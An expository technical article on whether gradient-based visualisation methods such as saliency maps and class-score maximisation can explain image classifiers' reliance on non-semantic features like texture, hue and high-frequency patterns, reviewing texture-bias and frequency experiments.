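# Can gradient-based visualisation explain non-semantic features in image classifiers?

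## What is a non-semantic feature, and what would count as explaining it?

Gradient-based visualisation is a family of techniques for finding which properties of an image drive an image classifier's output. They take the derivative of one of the classifier's outputs with respect to the pixels and turn it into a picture. Class-score maximisation uses the derivative to build, step by step, an image that scores highly for a chosen class. A saliency map uses it to mark the pixels of an existing photograph that matter most to the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied both techniques to a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

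If a gradient-based visualisation contains a beak, most people can interpret it. Classifiers can also respond to properties that are not objects or parts of objects, such as blur, a tint or fine-grained noise, and it is less clear how far these visualisations explain them.

### Class scores and input gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, green and blue value at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The classifier turns these into one number per class, the class score (or logit). A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of "goldfish" can therefore rise only because the score of "minivan" fell, which is why Simonyan and colleagues worked with the scores.

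Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below, and the responses of one filter across the image form a grid called a feature map or channel. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, describes how the first filters usually respond to edges at particular angles and to opposing colours, and later layers combine these into corners, curves and more complete patterns. Training adjusts the filters until the scores fit the labels, but nobody chooses what each filter responds to, so researchers have to work that out after training.

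Suppose the red value of a single pixel goes up slightly. How much does the score for "goldfish" move? The input gradient is the list of answers to that question for every pixel value in the image. In a linear classifier the answers are simply the weights. If

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c,$$

where $I$ is the image written as one long list, then the weight on each pixel value is its derivative, and it is the same for every image. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximate it by a linear function in the neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$:

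$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

This $w$ is the input gradient. If its entry for a pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by one unit raises the score by about 0.02. The estimate gets worse as the change grows, and the gradient differs from image to image. Computing it takes a single backward pass, using the same algorithm that trains the network. The definition doesn't refer to objects, so a large entry only means that a small change to the corresponding input value moves the score a lot.

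### Kinds of feature

Here, a feature is any property of an image that changes a class score. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature more broadly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, as any function $f$ that gives every image $x$ a real number, such as a score for how furry the image is. They call a feature useful if that number correlates with the correct label, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$, where $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

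A classifier may still not use a feature that is useful. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its images. The stamp therefore predicts cancer. A classifier trained on both sets of images might rely on the stamp or on the tissue, as a doctor would, and we can't tell which from the dataset alone.

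Semantic features are objects and their parts: a beak, a wheel. The non-semantic ones are a mixed bag. Texture is the pattern of a surface, like the spots on a leopard's coat. Style is the look of a picture regardless of where things are in it, like the brushwork that runs through a Van Gogh landscape. Hue, blur and pixel noise can slip into a dataset by accident, and Zhou and colleagues suggest how: a faulty conversion between colour encodings shifts the hue, a moving camera blurs the picture, and data loss in transmission scatters wrong pixels over it. High-frequency patterns are variations in brightness from one pixel to the next, such as a faint checkerboard with squares one pixel wide. (The spatial frequency of a pattern is how fast its brightness varies across the image, so broad shading has a low frequency.)

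Ilyas and colleagues add another kind, the non-robust feature, which has no name in photography. It is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images, but a change to the image too small for people to notice can reverse its link to the label. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people would recognise it as something like an ear or a tail.

### Style as a Gram matrix

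Style sounds like the vaguest item in that collection, but it has an exact definition. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted a numerical description of textures and built one from the feature maps of VGG-19, a convolutional network for object recognition. Write $F_{ik}$ for the response of channel $i$ at position $k$ in some layer. The Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

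$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}.$$

Each entry in the matrix is the sum, over all positions in the image, of the product of two channels' responses. For example, a toy layer might have four positions, one channel that responds to orange and another that responds to stripes. If both channels read 1, 0, 1, 0, their entry is 2. If the orange stripes move so that both channels read 0, 1, 0, 1, the entry is still 2, because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. But if the orange is at positions one and three and the stripes are at two and four, the entry is 0. The matrix therefore records that orange and stripes occur together, but not where they occur.

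The Gram matrix doesn't discard location completely. A unit in a deep layer responds to a sizeable patch of the image, so the arrangement within that patch is preserved. When Gatys and colleagues synthesised an image to match the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph, the result kept local structures but scrambled the overall layout. However, a yellow box near the bottom left corner of one source image also appeared near the bottom left of the synthesised image. They found that some channels respond strongly only along the image border, so the Gram matrix retains some information about position. They suspect this is caused by the zeros that the network adds around the edge of each image.

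Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, then used Gram matrices from several layers to represent artistic style. They rendered a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of *The Starry Night* by searching for an image that matched both the photograph's responses in one deep layer and the painting's Gram matrices. They concede that content and style cannot be completely separated.

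Their earlier texture experiments suggest that the overlap is large. A linear classifier that received only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer put the right label among its top five guesses for 87.7% of test photographs, against 88.6% for the full network. So a description that omits the layout of a scene can still contain nearly all the information needed to name the object in it. Finding that a classifier depends on style in this technical sense, meaning Gram statistics, would therefore not show that it ignores objects.

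The match with human ideas of texture is loose as well. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, took 5,640 images that people had sorted under 47 texture words, such as "striped" and "blotchy", and had an algorithm group them by the similarity of their Gram matrices. Identifying an image's exact word takes about 5.5 bits of information, and the groups recovered at most about 2.7, even in the best layers of the twelve networks tested. The test is demanding because the algorithm never saw the words, and a trained classifier might extract more from the same matrices. Still, the result shows that having similar Gram matrices is not the same as having the same texture to a person.

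Other researchers define texture without using a network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines it as repetitive patterns, high-frequency local variation and fine surface detail, and treats colour as a separate feature. A Gram matrix mixes colour and small shapes with these properties, so two experiments on "texture" may test different things.

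### Nameable, local, visible

People tend to conflate three questions about non-semantic features: whether the feature has a name, whether it sits in one region or spreads over the image, and whether people can see it. A few cases show that the answers vary independently.

| Feature | Has a ready name | Sits in one region | Visible to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird's beak | yes | yes | yes |
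| A watermark | yes | yes | yes |
| Leopard spots filling the frame | yes | no | yes |
| A painter's brushwork | partly | no | yes |
| A slight hue shift over the whole image | yes, once someone measures it | no | no |
| A very faint tint in one corner | yes, once someone measures it | yes | no |
| A non-robust pattern | no | either | no |

The first two rows have the same answers, but a beak is a semantic feature of a bird photograph and a watermark isn't. The two differ in how they relate to the task. The watermark is a borderline case for any definition because it is a nameable thing, but it belongs to the image file and has nothing to do with the bird.

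Surface pattern is a large part of what a pathologist looks for on a tissue slide, so calling it non-semantic would be a mistake. Burgert and colleagues compared models across fields and found that those for everyday photographs depended most on shape, those for medical images leaned on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. *Patch and Shuffle* (2025) covers a task in automated construction with cement-based materials where texture is the label itself. Recognisable content is a distraction in this task, so the images are cut into patches and shuffled, which leaves only fine surface detail for the classifier to use. Burgert and colleagues also shuffle patches, but they do it to measure how much a classifier suffers when it loses shape.

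A recent alternative defines the term by how a model behaves. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) compares a component's responses to real photographs with its responses to synthetic noise and smooth random gradients, and treats the component as semantically invariant if the responses are similar. This can be measured, but it changes which components count as semantic. A component that responds to fur would presumably respond differently to photographs and noise, and so would count as semantic. The narrower sense, in which semantic means objects and parts, fits the debate about visualisation better, since people expect to find objects and parts in the pictures.

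### Locating, naming and predicting

What should an explanation of such a feature deliver? The literature applies at least three standards, often without separating them.

An explanation can locate the feature. Zhou and colleagues turn this into a number. Add up the absolute importance that a saliency map gives to the pixels of a region, and divide by the total over the image:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}.$$

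If a classifier relies only on a watermark, the share of the map's attribution that falls on the watermark's region should be close to 1. A map of random numbers would score roughly the region's share of the area, so 5% for a region covering a twentieth of the image. The measure is useless for a feature that covers the entire image, because every map scores exactly 1. Zhou and colleagues therefore confine their planted artefacts (features they add to the training images so that they know what the model relies on) to a limited region, and even their hue shift covers only a vertical stripe.

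An explanation can also let a person name the feature, and a perfect location may not be enough for that. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes the complaint directly: a heat map shows which object or part mattered, but leaves open whether its colour, its pattern or its texture did. *Explaining in Style* (2021) adds that attributes without a location, such as size and colour, show up poorly in such maps. Both works propose rival methods, so they have a reason to stress the weakness, but the point holds up in a simple case. *GANMEX* (2020) considers a classifier that separates apples from oranges. Both fruits are round, so colour ought to be what distinguishes them. Yet common saliency methods, run with their usual reference images, often highlighted the edges of the fruit, and anyone looking at the map would conclude that the classifier goes by shape. (That it really goes by colour is an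 expectation in this example, and a reasonable one, rather than something the comparison of maps establishes.)

The third standard is that an explanation should let people predict how the output changes when the feature changes. A suspected watermark can be tested by running the classifier on pairs of images with and without it. Burgert and colleagues do something similar for whole categories of feature, by suppressing texture, shape or colour and measuring the loss of accuracy. It is difficult, however, to change only one of these at a time. When they checked their tools on 800 photographs, a filter that smooths surfaces but spares edges reduced their texture measure to 52% of its original value and their shape measure to 80%. Gaussian blur reduced texture to 35% and shape to 66%, so some of the accuracy a classifier loses under blur is due to lost shape.

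An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the next. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to list features that a network was sensitive to, and then to forecast whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Half of them saw saliency maps alongside the example images. The maps helped people notice particular features, but correct forecasts rose only from 55.1% to 60.7%. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which is related to the plain gradient but passes the output backwards under different rules. Forecasting the result for a new photograph is also harder than forecasting the effect of one deliberate change.

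For very small changes, the input gradient meets the third standard almost by definition. Multiplying the derivative at each pixel value by the planned change there, then adding up the products, approximates the change in the score. This works for a slight tint over the whole image as well as for a dab of paint on a beak. But someone has to think of trying the tint, and Zhou and colleagues point out that for almost any real dataset, nobody can foresee every artefact a classifier might have picked up.

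## How much do image classifiers rely on texture, noise and other non-semantic features?

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a suspected feature by changing that feature and recording the effect on the output. These tests don't need visualisation, so they can show independently how much non-semantic reliance a visualisation has to explain. Most of them concern texture, and the best-known one dates from 2018.

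### A cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tests whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. This result doesn't establish that the networks rely on texture, because a network trained only on photographs may fail on a drawing simply because it looks so unlike the training data.

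The cue-conflict experiment avoids this problem by keeping both cues in each image but taking them from different objects. The team used the style-transfer method of Gatys and colleagues to give photographs of one object the Gram statistics of another object's surface. One resulting image has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, gave this image a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant", and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

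The complete set has 1,280 images. They combine 160 objects with 48 textures from 16 broad categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, and all four networks had classified every source image correctly. People saw each mixture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

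where $n_s$ counts the answers that matched the shape and $n_t$ those that matched the texture. People scored 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet, unlike people, are strongly biased towards texture.

They also tested a modified ResNet-50 whose units each take input from at most 9 by 9 pixels of the image, an area too small to show an object's outline. Its top five guesses still included the right class for 70.0% of ImageNet test photographs, against 92.9% for the ordinary version, so much of ImageNet can be classified from tiny patches. To make texture unhelpful, the team repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting. The 9-pixel network reached only 10.0% on the repainted images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%, and its shape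 bias rose to 81%, so the architecture can use shape when texture no longer predicts the label.

### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced most of the preference for texture to the training images. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

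Standard ImageNet training, however, uses a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. A crop of a dog may show plenty of fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger random crops, colour distortion, blur, added noise and longer training, it reached 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found that the later layers of a CNN contain more information about shape than one could infer from its classifications.

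In *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) added copies of the ImageNet photographs to the training set, with surfaces smoothed by a filter that preserves edges. This improved results on sketches of ImageNet objects by up to 11.49%, as expected if the network relied less on texture. But accuracy on a dataset of textures also rose slightly, from 72.7% to 73.0%, which is harder to explain by a reduced reliance on texture.

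### Objections to the conflicting images

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the cue-conflict images. The first is that style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour along with texture. For instance, when chair texture is applied to the shape of a boat, a network that classifies the image as a chair may be responding to small chair-like shapes.

Second, style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. A CNN pools its responses over the whole image, so elephant skin contributes evidence at nearly every position, while the cat's outline contributes only where it appears. This gives the texture class an advantage it wouldn't have in a photograph.

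Their third objection is that the human participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards matching shapes when they were unsure. This could have exaggerated the gap between people and networks, but it doesn't affect the networks' scores.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, support the first objection in particular. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in these images and measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. If people can't agree on what the texture is, it is hard to say what a network has done when it gives the "texture" answer.

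The shape-bias formula also leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. In tests by Hermann and colleagues, ResNet-50's answers matched the shape for 11.7% of the conflicting images, the texture for 48.4% and neither for the remaining 40%. The reported bias of 19.5% is 11.7 divided by the sum of the first two figures. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers would get the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also let CNNs choose from all of ImageNet's labels instead of a preselected few. On average, the top answer then matched the texture for 21% of the images and the shape for 4%, but most answers matched neither.

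### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of making two cues conflict. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 broad categories and made four altered versions of each photograph.

Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles removes global shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also removes local shape because it breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel. An edge-preserving filter suppresses texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people also took part. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose from an alphabetical list of category names, with no icons to match, or answered "not clear".

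The table gives each model's accuracy on the altered images as a share of its accuracy on the originals. The "modern" ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one, but was trained for longer and with much more varied alterations of the training images. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions. The version here is a vision transformer, a type of network that relates patches across the whole image from the first layer.

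| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs aren't inherently biased towards texture, and that the 2018 experiment may have detected a dependence on local shape. With better training, the same architecture retained more than twice as much accuracy without local shape. An elaborate training recipe doesn't guarantee this improvement, since EfficientNet also had one and retained less than the standard ResNet-50.

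Two details of the design affect how to interpret the 80% and the 28%. The photographs were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and such classifications can stay correct when the image is somewhat degraded. The 16 categories are also coarse. A network only has to recognise a dog, whereas full ImageNet requires it to tell many breeds apart, often by their coats. When the team repeated the test on all thousand ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The loss from removing texture was almost twice as large as on the selected photographs, but local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

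The 28% has a different problem, because shuffling also adds a grid of artificial edges at the tile borders. As a control, the team drew only these borders onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy was 54% with the borders alone and 7% with shuffled tiles. So the borders can't account for the whole effect, but they lower accuracy a lot by themselves. Some of that drop may reflect a real loss of shape, since the lines also interrupt contours. The borders affected ConvNeXtV2 much less. Its accuracy was 91% with the borders alone and 35% with shuffled tiles.

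The team also suppressed two of the three cues (shape, texture and colour) at a time in several datasets of everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and almost zero with only colour.

### Medical and aerial images

For the comparison between fields mentioned in the previous section, Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on five medical datasets and five datasets of satellite or aerial images, and applied the same filters. Smoothing away texture had barely affected networks for everyday photographs, but it substantially reduced accuracy on all five satellite and aerial datasets. Many of the classes in these datasets, such as farmland or housing, are defined by a repeated surface pattern and have no characteristic outline. Converting the images to greyscale also reduced accuracy, even though they were all ordinary colour pictures with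 no infrared or other extra channels.

The medical results were more mixed. Removing colour greatly reduced performance on most datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing reduced performance moderately on tissue slides and blood cells and had little effect on retina and skin images.

When texture or colour was suppressed, aerial-image networks that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 20% less performance than networks trained from scratch.

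### Can a network prefer texture without relying on it?

The two experiments measure different things. Suppose a network computes its score for class $c$ as

$$S_c = 2s_c + 3t_c,$$

where $s_c$ is 1 if the shape in the image fits the class and 0 otherwise, and $t_c$ does the same for texture. An ordinary photograph of a cat gives the cat class a score of 5 and the elephant class 0. Put elephant skin on the cat, and the elephant class wins by 3 to 2. This network would follow texture in every conflict. But if a filter removes the texture from the photograph, the cat class still wins by 2 to 0, so accuracy doesn't change at all. The network has a complete preference for texture and, measured by accuracy, no reliance on it.

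In the same example, removing the texture lowered the cat score from 5 to 2 without changing the answer. A suppression test can miss this effect. Input gradients describe changes in the score, so a gradient-based method could correctly mark texture as important even in a network that makes no errors on the suppression test.

The published results are compatible with this kind of redundancy but don't show that it explains the whole disagreement, because the tests also use different images and definitions of texture. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which each image contains only one cue, using ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. They ranked all the labels by class score and recorded the correct label's rank. On their scale, where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49,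 compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. They interpret this as agreeing with the suppression study. However, the figure depends on the categories, which they chose so that both cues would be easy to recognise. Ordinary photographs don't have this balance.

In the most direct reply to the suppression study, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues object that nobody had checked whether the shape and texture filters were equally destructive. If shuffling removes more of the information that distinguishes a dog from a car than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further under shuffling regardless of what the network relies on.

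To put the filters on a common scale, they describe each image by a fixed set of wavelet features, which record brightness variations at several scales and positions without using a neural network. They then calculate how far apart the categories lie relative to the spread within each category. Call this ratio $J$. Their index of damage is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

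If the ratio falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, with grid distortion, which bends the image. At equal values of the index, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

It isn't clear that the calibration reversed the result, because the team also replaced tile shuffling with grid distortion, which leaves no cut edges. Even at one fixed setting of each filter, without any matching, four of the five CNNs did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Blur also removes some shape, whereas a distorted photograph of a dog may still contain a recognisable eye and ear, local shapes that shuffling into small tiles destroys. Both studies' findings could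 therefore be correct for the images they used.

Overfitting may partly explain why the clean categories lie far apart, because the team fitted the space that separates the categories on the same 800 clean images that define $J_{\text{clean}}$, with up to 512 dimensions. If so, the index would also measure how far a filter moves an image from its original features, regardless of whether the category is still recognisable.

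Despite the dispute, the size of the effect is roughly known. A ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy on the selected photographs when texture was suppressed with an edge-preserving filter, and 36% when it was suppressed with blur. The loss for the average ImageNet class was 38%. These networks use much more than texture, but a good explanation of them has to include it.

### High frequencies

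Blur removes both the fine patterns that people recognise as fur or bark and pixel-level patterns that people don't notice. If some band of spatial frequencies happens to predict the label in the training data, a classifier can use it and ignore the object, which is called a frequency shortcut. The blur results are consistent with some dependence on high frequencies, since the blur in the July 2026 study left only about 30% of the high-frequency energy. But they can't show whether the effect comes from losing invisible patterns, losing visible texture or weakening edges.

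Non-semantic features are easier to separate from semantic ones when the content of the image doesn't predict the label. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small CNN to identify which of 25 image generators had produced a picture. All the generators worked from the same captions, so recognising a dog or a street didn't help. The network scores patches of 64 by 64 pixels and averages the scores over the image. It identified the right generator for 98.9% of test images, and for 91.9% when given only a single patch.

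Livne and colleagues then filtered the test images. Accuracy was 46.1% when they removed the lower half of the frequency range, which contains most of the visible content, and 13.8% when they removed the upper half, not far above the 4% expected from guessing.

Filtering leaves open whether the missing frequencies carried the signal or whether the network simply copes badly with blurred input. The team therefore transplanted the high frequencies of one image into another:

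$$\tilde{x} = \text{low}(x_h) + \alpha \cdot \text{high}(x_d).$$

Here $x_h$ is the host image, $x_d$ is the donor, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the transplant. The split lies at 0.25 cycles per pixel, so the transplanted part consists of patterns that repeat at least once every four pixels. The host was a real photograph, a picture from another generator or a plain grey field. In all three cases, the network increasingly attributed the result to the donor's generator as $\alpha$ grew. The grey field is the clearest case because it has no content of its own.

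The team also cut the transplanted band into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shuffled the blocks before adding them to the host. Shuffling weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it, so most of the signal doesn't depend on where the patterns are in the image. The signal behaves like a very fine texture that covers the whole image and that people have no word for.

This is strong evidence that a CNN can base nearly all its decisions on such a pattern, but not that ImageNet classifiers do the same, because the task here is to detect the fine pattern and there is no object to recognise instead. The debate over non-robust features is about whether object classifiers use patterns that people can't see. Networks trained for more general purposes seem to discard much of this signal. In a smaller version of the task, a classifier working from raw pixels reached 91.3%, while one that received its input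 from CLIP reached only 55.6%.

The dependence on high frequencies also changed with the training data. Livne and colleagues trained a second copy of the network on images that included blurred, resized and JPEG-compressed versions. Blur and compression both weaken high frequencies. This copy was 83.3% accurate without the upper half of the frequency range but only 27.6% accurate without the lower half, the reverse of the original pattern. The two networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 98.0% and 98.9%, so that accuracy does not show that they use different parts of the spectrum.

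## How does class-score maximisation make an image of a class, and what does it show?

The tests in the previous section can only check features that someone already suspects, but class-score maximisation can also show features that nobody thought to test. It starts from a blank or random image and adjusts the pixels until the score for a chosen class is high, so anything that raises the score can appear in the image.

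### The procedure

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed searching for the input that most activates one unit of a network. They worked with networks that had learned from unlabelled images. In such networks, nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to a bird. A classifier has a separate output for each class, so Simonyan and colleagues could pick the output for the class they wanted to see.

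They began with an image of zeros. Their network had learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so a zero in every pixel means the average photograph. They then computed the input gradient of the class score, moved every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeated this on the new image:

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta \frac{\partial S_c(I)}{\partial I}.$$

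Here $\eta$ is the step size. At the end they added the average image back. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

This rule alone lets the pixel values grow without limit, because a stronger version of a pattern usually gets a higher score. Simonyan and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty and searched for

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

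where $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of all squared pixel values and $\lambda$ sets how expensive contrast is.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, one can solve this by hand. The score is $w \cdot I + b$, so the derivative of the whole objective is $w - 2\lambda I$. Setting it to zero gives

$$I^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}.$$

The picture is the weight pattern. For example, if an image has four pixels with weights 3, −1, 0 and 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best image has pixel values 15, −5, 0 and 10. The first pixel is much brighter than average, the second is slightly darker and the third is unchanged. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the contrast but does not change the pattern. The first step from a blank image already produces $\eta w$, a faint copy of the final result.

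Nothing in this calculation favours objects. If a linear classifier had learned that photographs of one class are slightly redder than the rest, its weights would be positive on every red value, and the image would be a red tint. If it had learned a one-pixel checkerboard, the image would contain that checkerboard at a strength proportional to its weight. If the method fails to reveal a non-semantic feature of a deep network, the cause must therefore lie in the network's non-linearity, in whatever else affects the image, or in the person looking at it.

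In a non-linear network, the gradient changes after each step as units switch on and off, so the procedure climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Suppose the score for "dog" is the larger of two linear responses, $f \cdot I$ for a face seen from the front and $p \cdot I$ for a profile, with weights of similar overall size. If the front-view response is slightly larger for the starting image, the gradient is $f$, and every step widens the gap. The final picture is $f/2\lambda$, with no trace of the profile, although the classifier recognises profiles equally well. Real networks can also add such responses together, and Simonyan and colleagues noticed that their pictures often combined several aspects of a class's appearance.

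### Why the score and not the probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the softmax probability because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. If there are two classes that both score 5 and one drops to 0, the other's probability rises from 50% to 99.3%. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less clear.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found the same difference in quality but aren't sure about the reason. The softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The derivative of the probability is

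$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I} \right).$$

With a thousand classes, $P_c$ starts at around 0.001, so the first steps are tiny. A logarithmic form of the probability is usually easier to optimise, but in their experience it did no better. Probabilities worked well when a generative model kept the image realistic.

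The formula also shows a drawback of using scores. The bracket subtracts the average effect on all classes, so a pattern that raises every score equally cancels out. Such a pattern does not affect which class scores highest, yet it can appear in a picture made by maximising the class score. A sharp edge in the picture of a husky might be evidence for huskies, or it might raise the scores of most classes.

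### Where the fine patterns come from

The plain procedure produces an image full of noise. Olah and colleagues report that if it runs for long enough, the image also shows some of what the unit detects in photographs, but high-frequency patterns dominate. They don't fully understand why these patterns form, but they trace them partly to the way networks shrink an image between layers.

Many filters move across the image two pixels at a time. If such a filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 contribute to two responses each, while pixels 4 and 6 contribute to only one. If all the weights are equal, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions this gives a fine grid unrelated to the class, and each step of the ascent adds a little more of it to the image. Pooling, where a network keeps only the largest or the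 average response in a small block, has a similar effect.

The data also affect the result. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. The input gradient often has large high-frequency components, so the ascent moves the image away from anything that resembles a photograph. Both papers connect the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in a way that makes a classifier give a wrong answer.

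The patterns raise the class score, so they reflect a real property of the network. But they may not influence how it classifies ordinary photographs, where they may never occur at that strength.

### Hand-made image priors

To get a recognisable picture, researchers add an image prior, which steers the result towards natural-looking images. The simplest priors are written by hand, and each suppresses fine patterns in a different way.

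The norm penalty in Simonyan and colleagues' objective limits contrast but does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. For example, the eight-pixel rows 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 and 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 both have a squared norm of 4, so a clean edge and a one-pixel stripe pattern receive the same penalty.

**Total variation** adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels instead:

$$\text{TV}(I) = \sum_{i,j} |I_{i+1,j} - I_{i,j}| + |I_{i,j+1} - I_{i,j}|.$$

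The row with the edge has a total variation of 1, and the striped row has 7. Subtracting total variation from the score penalises fine stripes. Some researchers blur the image slightly after each step, which has a similar effect because blurring weakens high frequencies the most. Olah and colleagues note that both methods also discourage legitimate fine detail such as edges. The same must hold for fine texture or noise that the classifier uses. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges solves only part of this problem.

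**Random shifts and scalings** change the image slightly before each gradient step, so only patterns that keep the score high despite these changes can build up. In each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels.

In the linear case, maximising the average score over all shifts gives the average of the shifted weight patterns, divided by $2\lambda$. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, a shift of one pixel reverses them and the average is zero. Broad patterns barely change when shifted, so they remain in the average.

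For a linear classifier, then, shifting has the same effect as blurring. But if a deep network responds to a fine pattern wherever the pattern appears, every shift leaves the score high and the pattern can remain in the image. In principle, random shifts should therefore suppress fine texture less than total variation does. Scaling and rotation suppress it more than shifts do, because resampling blurs patterns only a pixel or two wide.

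**Fourier parametrisation** stores the image as a set of waves and adjusts their strengths instead of the pixel values. Suppose the strength of wave $k$ in the image is $a_k z_k$, where $a_k$ is a fixed scale and $z_k$ is the number that the procedure adjusts. By the chain rule, a gradient step on $z_k$ changes the strength of the wave by

$$\eta \, a_k^2 \, g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to that strength. In photographs, fine waves are much weaker than broad ones, so a natural choice makes $a_k$ inversely proportional to the spatial frequency. A wave ten times as fine then grows a hundred times more slowly.

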